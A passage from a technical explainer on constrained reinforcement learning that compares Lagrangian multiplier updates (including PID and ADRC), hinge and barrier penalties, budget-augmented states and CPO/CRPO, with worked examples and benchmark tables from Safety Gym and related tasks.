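Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so they are linear in the occupation measure. By an earlier result, the average of two occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some policy. A single policy therefore exists halfway between B and C, with return 19 and cost 14.5. It makes random choices during the episode, so it doesn't need a coin toss beforehand to choose between B and C. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, and a standard theorem then gives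 a gap of zero.

A neural network can't represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if it can match any policy to within ε, the two policies' occupation measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that is 100ε. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore make this difference as small as desired, but it has to match the policy more closely when distant rewards matter more.

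The theorem doesn't show how to find the answer. Calculating the highest L at even one value of λ requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, which Paternain and colleagues acknowledge is intractable for general policies.

The theorem also assumes that actions lead from state to state with fixed probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which one of these probabilities is known only to within a range, and the policy is judged by its worst case. The gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. A designer who wants the limit to hold despite such uncertainty therefore can't rely on the theorem.

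### A tie at the correct multiplier

Even with a gap of zero and the correct λ, maximising L can produce the wrong policy. Suppose an agent has two actions. One earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, the other earns 0 and costs 0, and the limit is 0.5. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, both R and C equal p. The best feasible policy is p = 0.5, with a return of 0.5. The Lagrangian is

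L = p − λ(p − 0.5) = p(1 − λ) + 0.5λ

The highest L is 1 − 0.5λ (at p = 1) when λ is below 1, and 0.5λ (at p = 0) when λ is above 1. The smallest of these maxima is 0.5, at λ = 1. This equals the best feasible return, so the gap is zero, as the theorem states.

At λ = 1, however, the terms in p cancel and every policy scores 0.5. The constrained optimum, p = 0.5, ties with p = 1, which has twice the permitted cost, and with p = 0, which has zero return. At any other λ, either p = 0 or p = 1 is the only best policy. No value of λ therefore makes p = 0.5 the only policy that maximises L.

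*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an ordinary task in which a robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. The optimal policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability, but no fixed weighting of the time spent in the three regions ensures that the robot learns it.

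They also prove that if λ keeps changing and the agent always uses a policy that is best for the current λ, its behavior satisfies the limits in the long run and its average return is nearly optimal. In the two-action example with a learning rate of 0.2, a λ of 0.95 makes the agent choose p = 1. Its cost is 0.5 over the limit, so λ rises to 1.05. The agent then chooses p = 0, and λ falls back to 0.95. Over time the cost and the return both average 0.5, although each policy the agent uses either exceeds the limit or earns no return.

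That guarantee covers the whole sequence of policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that one can't stop at some round and claim that the current policy is close to optimal. Yet researchers normally deploy the last policy from training. To address this, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make λ one of the agent's inputs and keep updating it after deployment.

The example is extreme because it assumes the agent finds the best policy in every round. PPO changes the policy only a little at a time, so an agent may settle at an intermediate p or oscillate around it. Whoever trains the agent still has to measure the final policy's cost, because a high L is no evidence that the policy is feasible.

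### Why L cannot rank agents

Values of L are even less useful for comparing agents from different training runs, because each run ends with its own λ. Suppose one run produces B with λ = 0.5, giving L = 24 + 0.5 = 24.5. Another run produces A with λ = 0.1, giving L = 30 − 3.5 = 26.5. A scores higher even though its cost is 35 above the limit.

A third run whose multiplier rose to 1 might produce D, the robot that stands still. Its L is 0 + 25 = 25, which is also higher than B's. The formula adds λ points for every unit of the cost limit that D leaves unused, so at λ = 5 the same robot would score 125.

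The problem remains even when every agent is feasible, as B and D show. Dropping the term λd doesn't help either, because R − λC still weights cost differently for each agent. If training has fully converged, either C equals d or λ is zero, so L equals R and ranking the agents by return gives the same order without λ.

Like β, the multiplier depends on the units of reward, as Stooke and colleagues point out. A λ of 2 in one task and 0.2 in another therefore doesn't mean the first limit is ten times harder to meet.

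### Oscillation and PID control

In the four rounds above, λ was still rising in round 3, although the cost had already dropped from 60 to 38. The update rule causes this delay. Unless λ has been reset to zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past differences between cost and limit, so it keeps growing as long as the cost is above the limit. λ peaks just as the violation ends, and its high value then pushes the cost well below the limit. It then falls slowly, and by the time it is low again, the agent has returned to its shortcuts.

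Engineers call this integral control because the controller responds to accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues plotted cost and λ for a four-legged robot in Safety Gym and found that the two oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

Proofs that these methods converge still allow violations during training. Stooke and colleagues note that the proofs have relied on changing λ more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

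A higher learning rate makes the waves smaller and shorter, but in the experiments of Stooke and colleagues it eventually reduced the return. At the highest rates, λ swung between extremes from one round to the next, and the agent spent little time learning the task. They therefore added two terms to the update, giving a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the standard type in industrial control:

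λ = K_P × (C − d) + K_I × I + K_D × (C − C_previous)

The term I sums C − d over all rounds so far and can't fall below zero. The last bracket is zero unless the cost has risen since the previous round, and λ can't be negative. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update.

The proportional term responds to the current violation, so it shrinks as soon as the cost starts to fall. With K_I = 0.005 and K_P = 0.01, the four measured costs in the table would give λ values of 0.525, 0.55, 0.495 and 0.29, compared with 0.175, 0.30, 0.365 and 0.34 before. λ is high from the start and begins to fall in round 3. The derivative term can raise λ before there is any violation, for example when the cost rises from 10 to 20 and both values are below the limit.

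Stooke and colleagues tested the proportional term on four Safety Gym tasks, over a wide range of K_I. They summed the cost above the limit over all training rounds and compared it with the final return. The proportional term reduced total violations for all but the highest values of K_I. On the task they analysed most closely, it also gave combinations of high return and low violation that the ordinary update didn't reach at any learning rate.

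They also tried scaling the cost part of the update so that reward and cost influence the policy equally at λ = 1. With this scaling, learning was nearly identical whether they multiplied all rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10, but it differed greatly without it.

Later comparisons disagree about how much PID helps. The *Case Study* published with OmniSafe, another library of safe reinforcement learning code, reports large oscillations for PPO-Lagrangian and attributes them to the difficulty of choosing the starting value and learning rate of λ. With the PID version, the oscillations were much less extreme.

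*Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In its Car Goal task, both had an average return of 2.91. The average cost was 13.72 with PID and 16.65 without, but one episode in a hundred exceeded a cost of 83 with PID and 64 without. The ordinary multiplier was used with TRPO, a different learning algorithm from PPO, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

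PID's advantage is clearer on the Doom tasks of Tomilin and colleagues. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the results for all 18 combinations of task and level. PID had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian in every one. Its final cost was within the limit in 9 and never exceeded it by more than 5 per cent. PPO-Lagrangian was within the limit in only 3, and at level 3 of Remedy Rush its cost was 9.74 against a limit of 5.

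### Two update rules from 2026

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID is still fragile because its three coefficients have to be tuned for each task. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which adds a moving target and a running estimate of disturbances to the update. The target starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to d, so λ doesn't have to remove the whole excess at once. The estimate covers everything other than λ that is pushing the cost up or down, such as noise or the agent's own learning, and the update compensates for it. They prove that PID is a special case of their rule.

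They report that ADRC reduces the rate of violations by up to 74 per cent, their size by up to 89 per cent and the average cost by up to 67 per cent. These are best-case figures from the method's own developers. In the CarPush task, PPO broke the limit in 68 per cent of training with the ordinary multiplier, 62 per cent with PID and 42 per cent with ADRC. In RacecarGoal, the figures were 81, 72 and 47 per cent. ADRC made little difference in RacecarGoal when the learning algorithm was TD3, with figures of 75, 73 and 71 per cent.

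Across four learning algorithms and these two tasks, agents with ADRC still broke the limit in 29 to 71 per cent of training. ADRC also has its own coefficients, and changing one of them from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate in RacecarGoal from 20 to 70 per cent. The higher rate was still below PID's 79 per cent in the same test, but the increase is large for a method meant to reduce the need for tuning.

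Yu and colleagues observe that, for a fixed policy and a λ bounded between zero and some maximum, the λ that minimises L is zero whenever the cost is below the limit and the maximum whenever it is above. With a limit of 25, λ would jump from zero to its maximum as the cost rose from 24.9 to 25.1. The ordinary update changes λ in small steps, which smooths this jump but also delays the response.

Structural dual adaptation replaces the switch with a λ that grows smoothly as the cost increases. In each round, it finds λ by solving a small optimisation problem that penalises λ squared. The method also computes a weighted average cost, which gives more weight to the episodes that score best after the penalty. The penalty starts when the average cost plus the weighted average cost exceeds the limit. For example, if the average is 15 and the weighted average is 12, their sum is 27, so the penalty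 already applies at a limit of 25. When every episode has the same cost, the two averages are equal, so the penalty starts once that cost exceeds half the limit.

Yu and colleagues tested their method on Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, where 6.7 per cent of training updates broke the limit, compared with 38.7 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian. On the two-legged Walker2d, theshares were 13.0 and 41.7 per cent. The return on Ant was almost the same, at 3,200 compared with 3,206 for PPO-Lagrangian. In the Doom tasks, only their method kept its average cost within the limit in all 18 settings.

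These are also the developers' own figures, and the Ant and Walker2d comparison doesn't include PID. Some of the improvement comes from starting early. A simpler version with a penalty that always starts at half the limit broke the limit in 24.8 per cent of updates on Ant. The timing of the multiplier's changes improved, but the multiplier didn't become steadier. Its average change between updates was 0.0865, more than ten times the 0.0075 of PPO-Lagrangian.

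In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trace the instability partly to inaccurate estimates of future cost early in training, which push λ in the wrong direction. They also blame the irregular shape of L as a function of the agent's actions, and add a squared penalty to smooth it near the limit. If the cost estimates are a large part of the problem, a better update rule for λ can fix only part of it.

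### Fixed and adjusted multipliers on eight tasks

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues compared adjusted multipliers with the best fixed ones they could find, using eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, a small robot navigates among hazards, and in the other four, a simulated creature runs as fast as it can under a speed limit.

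For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed values of λ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They then picked the fixed value that best suited each of two cost limits and compared it with the ordinary update and a PID update trained for the same limits. They ran each setting with ten random seeds, for a total of 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

Plotting return against cost for the 25 fixed values gives an estimate of each task's Pareto frontier. In PointCircle1, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and then nearly flat, so tightening the cost limit below 20 loses a lot of return, and loosening it above 20 gains little. In PointButton1, the slope is roughly constant. In the Hopper task, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to 300, and then steep again.

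The Hopper result is hard to reconcile with the duality theorem, which implies that the true frontier never becomes steeper as the cost rises. Differences between seeds, incomplete training or Spoor and colleagues' smoothing of the curves could each explain the discrepancy. The estimated frontiers show what PPO achieved on these tasks and may fall short of the true frontiers.

The table gives the average return and cost over the last 5 per cent of training. Bold marks the highest return among methods whose average cost is within the limit.

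| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Ordinary update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 10 | **43.42 / 3.91** | 42.43 / 9.61 | 41.30 / 4.10 |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 45.16 / 4.75 | 41.80 / 19.94 | **46.10 / 23.37** |
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 5.80 / 8.49 | **6.62 / 9.06** | 22.34 / 27.47 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 23.80 / 25.48 | 22.83 / 25.52 | 24.73 / 30.84 |
| PointButton1 | 10 | 0.28 / 11.39 | **0.47 / 7.78** | 3.83 / 15.56 |
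| PointButton1 | 25 | 3.79 / 14.11 | 5.59 / 26.73 | **5.41 / 24.85** |
| PointPush1 | 10 | 0.88 / 11.88 | **0.59 / 8.88** | 1.98 / 10.68 |
| PointPush1 | 25 | 4.96 / 28.05 | 4.38 / 25.35 | **5.49 / 20.36** |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 / 6.31 | **1,683 / 24.54** | 1,444 / 26.56 |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 / 428.91 | 1,683 / 357.75 | **1,713 / 347.49** |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 / 2.96 | **3,128 / 22.64** | 3,132 / 29.82 |
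| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 / 410.22 | **3,400 / 381.70** | 4,089 / 417.78 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 / 4.82 | 2,746 / 22.26 | **2,965 / 16.76** |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | **4,089 / 283.79** | 2,940 / 315.36 | 3,366 / 386.97 |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 / 0.52 | 3,387 / 27.75 | **3,332 / 18.60** |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 / 506.27 | **2,727 / 323.48** | 2,204 / 376.74 |

The ordinary update is best in seven of the 16 comparisons, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining one, PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, all three exceed the limit. The best method often changes with the limit. In PointCircle1, the fixed multiplier is best at 10 and PID at 25, so testing only one of these limits could have made either method look better.

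Many of the wins are narrow. In PointCircle1 at a limit of 10, the three returns are within about two points of each other, while their standard deviations across seeds range from 3 to 5. Several results also depend on the strict rule about the limit. In Walker2d at a limit of 400, PID loses to the ordinary update because its cost is 18 over the limit, although its return is almost 700 higher.

The ordinary update kept its average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases, compared with 9 for PID and 9 for the fixed multiplier. This favours adjusting λ, since choosing the fixed values had already required 250 training runs per task. But the fixed multiplier was sometimes a weak baseline. In PointCircle1, its cost was only 4.75 against a limit of 25, which Spoor and colleagues attribute to the smoothing of the curve they used to choose it.

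When Spoor and colleagues fixed the multiplier λ, they still used the scaling from Stooke and colleagues, which keeps rebalancing the influence of reward and cost during training. The number of points that the agent effectively loses per unit of cost can therefore change even when λ doesn't.

The comparison is also limited for PID. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and no derivative term, and they acknowledge that a broader search would reveal more. These low coefficients may explain why PID's cost was still 27.47 in PointGoal1, where the limit was 10. If the violation had been 17 in every round, the integral term would have added only about 3 to λ by the end of the 1,750 rounds. The table also omits violations earlier in training, which PID was designed to reduce.

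Averages over ten seeds can hide large differences between individual agents. In Walker2d, agents trained with a fixed multiplier had an average cost of 410 at a limit of 400, but the standard deviation was 319, so some were far over the limit and others far below it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, so that the deployed agent is more likely to meet the real one. They recommend testing every method at several limits, including at least one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter. They suggest limits of 20 and 150 for PointCircle1, and 15 and 40 for PointGoal1.

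## Penalties that begin at the cost limit

The weighted sum and the Lagrangian score both give an agent credit for reducing cost that is already below the limit. A hinge penalty removes this credit by subtracting points only for the part of the cost above the limit:

score = R − κ · max(0, C − d)

The term max(0, C − d) equals C − d when the policy's cost C exceeds the limit d, and zero otherwise. A feasible policy's score is therefore its return, while an infeasible policy loses κ points for each unit of excess cost.

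### How large the coefficient has to be

In the two-action problem, where R and C both equal p and the limit is 0.5, no multiplier made the correct policy, p = 0.5, the only optimal one. A hinge penalty can, with a score of p up to the limit and p − κ(p − 0.5) above it.

| κ | Score at p = 0 | Score at p = 0.5 | Score at p = 1 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | p = 1, at twice the limit |
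| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Any p from 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | p = 0.5 |

The switch happens at κ = 1, which is the optimal λ in this problem, and the threshold is generally the optimal λ in other problems too. The optimal λ is the return an agent gains per unit of cost above the limit, at least for small violations, so a larger κ makes the penalty for a violation exceed the return gained from it. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact because a finite coefficient is enough to make the highest-scoring policy the solution of the constrained problem.

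*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) states the condition as κ ≥ λ, using the largest λ if there are several constraints, and *CSPO* (2026) repeats it. The middle row of the table shows that equality isn't enough, since p = 1 ties with the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues' proof shows that no violating policy can score higher than the constrained optimum, but it doesn't rule out ties. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that κ has to be larger than the multiplier, which is the safer condition.

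In theory, κ has no upper bound, which is an advantage over the fixed rate β. Among the five robots with d = 25, B has the highest hinge score for any κ above 6/35, or 0.171. At κ = 5 it still scores 24, whereas the weighted sum at β = 5 selected D, the robot that stands still. The threshold is slightly above the optimal λ of 0.167 because a small duality gap remains when the robots can't mix policies. The threshold depends on the units of reward, as the switching points for β did, and a designer doesn't know it before training.

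Squaring the excess makes the penalty smoother but no longer exact. In the two-action problem, p − κ(p − 0.5)² is highest at p = 0.5 + 1/(2κ), provided κ is at least 1. The best p is therefore 0.75 at κ = 2 and 0.55 at κ = 10, and it stays above the limit however large κ is. This happens because a squared penalty is almost flat just above the limit, so a small violation barely lowers the score. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) makes the same point about quadratic penalties in general. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) uses a squared hinge for its main method, but prefers the plain hinge for the theory of problems whose objectives have kinks.

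### P3O

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) applies the hinge to every policy update. In Remedy Rush, its agent kept collecting health items while PPOCost's agent stood idle. After running a batch of episodes, the algorithm uses the cost advantages to predict a candidate policy's cost. If the predicted cost is within the limit, the update is the same as in ordinary PPO. Otherwise, the algorithm subtracts κ for each unit of predicted excess.

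Suppose the robot's measured cost is 20 and the limit is 25. An update that would raise the cost to 23 has no penalty, and one that would raise it to 30 has a penalty of 5κ. If the measured cost is 60, every update that leaves it above 25 has a penalty, and the penalty shrinks as the cost falls. P3O can therefore start from an unsafe policy without a separate recovery procedure.

The prediction assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the old one, which is only roughly true. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case error from this assumption grows in proportion to κ and to the square root of the distance between the two policies, so making κ very large for safety also increases the error. They suggest raising κ step by step up to a maximum, or rescaling the advantages so that one fixed κ suits many tasks. They found that results with rescaling were stable over a wide range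 of κ.

P3O has no penalty below the limit, so nothing slows the agent down as it approaches. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) argue in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* that an agent that reaches the limit too early is more likely to get stuck with a policy that is safe but earns little. Their method, C3PO, starts the penalty below the limit and moves the starting point at each update, so that the agent can use only a fraction w of its remaining allowance each time. With w = 0.5, a limit of 25 and a current cost of 5, the penalty starts at 15. If the agent reaches 15, the next penalty starts at 20, and if it reaches 20, the one after starts at 22.5. The agent can still get arbitrarily close to the limit, but only over several updates. Setting w = 1 gives P3O.

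### The right winner in the wrong order

The guarantee for exact penalties covers only the best policy. At κ = 0.2, the five robots score as follows:

| Policy | R | C | Excess over 25 | Hinge score at κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| A | 30 | 60 | 35 | 23 |
| E | 17 | 15 | 0 | 17 |
| C | 14 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B correctly ranks first, but A ranks second, above three safe robots, although it spends more than twice the permitted number of steps in hazards. A team whose training runs produced only A, C, D and E would therefore select A, even though E is feasible and does useful work.

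As κ rises, A falls below E at κ = 0.371, below C at 0.457 and below D at 0.857. However, no fixed κ ranks every infeasible policy below every feasible one. A robot with a return of 24 and a cost of 25.1 exceeds the limit by only 0.1, so ranking it below the robot that stands still requires a κ above 240. Anyone who treats the limit as strict has to accept that ranking, though some people would consider it absurd.

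### Average excess and excess per episode

P3O compares the average cost with the limit. One can instead work out the excess in each episode and average afterwards:

- hinge on average cost: κ · max(0, average episode cost − d)
- hinge on each episode's cost: κ · average of max(0, episode cost − d)

The two formulas give different rankings for the two robots described earlier, which both have an average cost of 24. The first robot spends 24 steps in hazards in every episode, and the second spends 240 in one episode out of ten. Suppose their returns are 24 and 26. With d = 25, the first formula penalizes neither robot, so the second scores higher. Under the second formula, the second robot's bad episode exceeds the limit by 215 steps, an average of 21.5 per episode. With κ = 0.2, the penalty is 4.3, which lowers its score to 21.7, below the first robot's 24.

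The per-episode penalty is never smaller than the penalty on the average cost, because safe episodes can't offset dangerous ones. It is therefore suitable when a good episode can't undo the harm done in a bad one, but for costs such as worn carpet or wasted electricity, it penalises variation between episodes that does no damage.

### Barrier penalties

A hinge penalty allows violations and subtracts points for them. A barrier penalty instead grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit from below, so an agent that starts inside the limit has a strong reason to stay there. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, add a logarithmic barrier to PPO. In terms of return and cost, the score is

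R + log(d − C) / t

where t controls how sharp the barrier is. When C is close to d, the logarithm is a large negative number. With a larger t, the barrier has little effect until the cost is very near the limit.

The best policy under this score stays below the cost limit. In the two-action problem, the score is highest at p = 0.5 − 1/t, which is 0.45 for t = 20 and 0.48 for t = 50. The lost return is 1/t, the maximum that Liu and colleagues prove for a single constraint. They found that a larger t increased both reward and cost but slowed convergence, and they suggest a binary search for a t that balances these effects.

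The logarithm is undefined when C is at or above d, so an unsafe agent can't use the score to improve. Zhang and colleagues object that the method therefore needs a safe policy to start from, or a way to recover one. Even a safe agent can have the same problem when the algorithm estimates cost from a few episodes. Robot B's true cost is 24, but about two in five of the ten-episode tests described earlier would measure it above 25, where the barrier is undefined.

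*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) avoids this by replacing the curve with a straight line just before the limit. The line continues past the limit, so the penalty there stays finite and increases at a constant rate, as a hinge penalty does.

### Letting the agent see its budget

To keep each episode's cost below a limit, an agent needs to track the cost it has already incurred. It can take another unsafe shortcut and stay within the limit after 5 unsafe steps, but not after 25. Usually the agent observes only its surroundings, so it behaves the same way in both cases.

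*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) gives a minimal example. At each step, an agent can stay and collect a point or end the episode, and its total should be at most 1. If the limit applies to the average and the agent has no memory, its best policy is to stay with a probability of about one half at each step. It then collects nothing in about half of its episodes, 1 point in a quarter, and 2 or more in the rest. An agent that can see its running total collects exactly 1 every time.

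*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses state augmentation, adding the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes. The budget starts at the cost limit d and falls by the cost of each step. The agent receives its normal reward until the budget drops below zero, then a fixed penalty of −n at every remaining step. The aim is for every episode to stay within the limit with probability one, which is much stricter than limiting the average cost. In theory, only an infinite n guarantees this, so in practice n is a large number. These changes are all made to the environment, so an ordinary learning algorithm can train on it.

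Sootla and colleagues tested Sauté RL on a double pendulum with a budget of 40. Agents trained with a limit on average cost met it by prioritizing the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so costs varied widely between episodes. Sauté RL had the best overall performance. When the remaining budget was hidden from the agent but the penalty was kept, the agent became overcautious, with costs well below the limit and much worse task performance. In a simpler pendulum task, hiding the budget did little damage because every episode started in nearly the same position and used up the budget in a similar way.

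The penalty n also needed tuning. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute the rise to numerical problems, since the normal signal was between 0 and 1 per step. On Safety Gym tasks, a few episodes still exceeded the budget, so the trained agents did not meet the guarantee.

An agent that observes its budget can also work with several limits. Agents trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, except that a few episodes went over the limit. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept costs within the limit more reliably.

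The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also augments the state, by showing the agent the Lagrange multiplier λ. After deployment, λ starts at zero and rises whenever the agent falls short of a requirement, so it works more like a record of past shortfalls than a budget for the current episode. The method's guarantee covers only the long-run average, whereas Sauté RL is designed to keep each episode within its limit.

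### The 2026 critique and utility-constrained policies

Moghimi and Ávila Pires object that Sauté RL's flat penalty treats all violations as equally bad. Once the robot has used up its budget, it receives −n at every step whether it drives through another hazard or avoids it. It therefore has no reason to avoid further hazards, and the learning algorithm gets little information about how to improve an unsafe episode. They also cite a proof that dynamic programming, the method underlying most reinforcement learning algorithms, can't optimise such an all-or-nothing objective when episodes have no fixed end and later rewards are discounted.

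*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses a penalty that grows with the cost. In Moghimi and Ávila Pires's account, the agent loses nothing until it exceeds the budget. At that step it loses points for all the cost accumulated in the episode, and after that it loses points for each new unit of cost. With a budget of 25 and a coefficient of 1, the 26th unsafe step subtracts 26 points, whereas a per-episode hinge would subtract 1. They consider this better than a flat penalty because the agent loses more points for worse violations, but the sudden drop is hard for a neural network to predict.

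Their other objection applies to both methods, because each merges reward and penalty into one signal before the network learns to predict it. Stooke and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate networks.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires propose utility-constrained policies (UCP), which keep reward and cost separate until the policy update. The agent sees the cost it has accumulated so far. One set of networks predicts future reward, and another predicts the whole distribution of future cost. The algorithm uses that distribution to calculate the expected excess over the budget, which is the per-episode hinge. It then subtracts λ times this excess from the expected return and adjusts λ during training. UCP is still a Lagrangian method, but it constrains the excess in each episode instead of the average cost.

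The method can't require the average excess to be exactly zero without violating Slater's condition, which the zero-duality-gap theorem assumes. An excess can't be negative, so no policy could be strictly below that limit. The method therefore allows a small tolerance, which also lets λ fall when the agent is safe.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires ran the clearest test of the per-episode hinge. They compared versions of UCP with the same basic design on CarGoal1, with a budget of 25. In CarGoal1, a simulated car has to reach goals among hazards.

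| Version | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCP, limit on each episode's excess | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| UCP, limit on average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| UCP trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Limit on average cost, accumulated cost hidden | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

Changing the constraint from average cost to per-episode excess reduced the share of episodes over budget from 36.4 to 9.4 per cent and lost only 0.7 points of return. Multiplying that share by the typical overshoot gives an average excess of about 0.6 steps per episode, down from 7.6. The version trained for a single budget almost eliminated violations but lost another 3.2 points of return.

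These figures don't support Moghimi and Ávila Pires's further suggestion that stricter limits can improve results even when researchers judge agents by average cost. The agent in the last row is the best under the CMDP because it has the highest return of the four and is feasible on average, but it exceeds the cost limit in nearly three episodes out of ten. Moghimi and Ávila Pires acknowledge that UCP lacks a theoretical analysis, including any proof of how close its policies are to optimal.

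## Training methods that keep reward and cost apart

Some methods keep reward and cost separate when they update the policy, for example by increasing return while treating cost as a constraint on the update. Unlike penalty methods, which first combine the two into one number, they don't require a penalty coefficient chosen in advance. However, each method still has a setting or fallback rule that determines how much return the agent gives up for safety.

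### Limiting each update with CPO

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced a method of the same name (CPO) that applies the cost limit to every update. They wanted every policy during training to stay close to the limit, not only the final one. A round has four steps:

1. The robot runs a batch of episodes. The algorithm measures the cost C and estimates how small changes to the policy would affect return and cost.
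2. It looks for the change that raises return most while keeping the estimated cost at or below d. The new policy must also stay within a trust region, which limits how far its action probabilities can move from the old ones. The cost estimate is linear, so doubling a change doubles its estimated effect.
3. If no change in the trust region brings the estimated cost within the limit, the algorithm takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers cost as fast as possible.
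4. It checks the proposed change against the collected data and shortens it if necessary.

Suppose the robot's policy has two adjustable numbers. Raising the first by x makes it readier to cut through hazards, and raising the second by y makes it drive faster on clear floor. Near the current policy, return changes by 4x + 3y and cost by 10x, and the trust region allows any change with x² + y² ≤ 1. With d = 25, CPO makes these updates:

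| Measured cost | Change (x, y) | Estimated cost afterwards | Change in return | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.8, 0.6) | 18 | +5 | 0 |
| 19 | (0.6, 0.8) | 25 | +4.8 | 0.175 |
| 25 | (0, 1) | 25 | +3 | 0.4 |
| 33 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 25 | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| 60 | (−1, 0) | 50 | −4 | None (recovery step) |

The last column gives the multiplier that would produce the same change in a Lagrangian method. CPO therefore still has an exchange rate between return and cost, but it calculates a new one each round from the current cost and the limit, regardless of past violations.

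At a cost of 60, a single update can lower the cost by at most 10, which is not enough to meet the limit, so CPO takes the recovery step. This step loses 4 points of return, and CPO would take it even if it lost 400. Recovery begins at a cost of 35 in this example. A larger trust region would raise this threshold but make the linear estimate less reliable.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an ordinary update exceeds the limit d by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where δ is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this allows the cost to exceed d by up to about 1,400ε. If the cost at each step is 0 or 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway, so with d = 25 the bound guarantees nothing once ε is above about 0.05.

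Most of the experiments included a safety margin to offset approximation errors. The algorithm raises the cost of each step by a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. The margin almost completely compensated for the errors, but a designer who adds one also gives up some return.

In simulated tasks such as running in a circle without leaving a safe zone, CPO kept cost near the limit, while a Lagrangian method often exceeded the limit or overcorrected. Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties. With a penalty coefficient of 1, a four-legged robot accumulated very high costs in the circle task, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

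Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, found the opposite about CPO and Lagrangian methods. They averaged results over 18 Safety Gym tasks and expressed them as a percentage of unconstrained PPO's result.

| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.0% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |

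CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, but it exceeded the cost limit. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, it exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did and earned 55 per cent of PPO's return. Ray and colleagues attribute the violations to approximation errors and infer that these tasks are harder than those in the 2017 experiments.

They also left out the learned safety margin, used only three random seeds and tuned each method by hand, so the result may not apply to better versions of CPO. Researchers still build on CPO, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* does with its trust-region update.

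### Alternating between reward and cost with CRPO

Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in *CRPO* (2020), uses only one signal, return or cost, in each update. After a batch of episodes, it compares the estimated cost with d + η, where d is the cost limit and η is a small tolerance. If the estimate is at or below this level, the algorithm takes one step to raise return. Otherwise, it takes one step to lower cost. If several costs exceed their limits, the algorithm can choose any one of them to lower.

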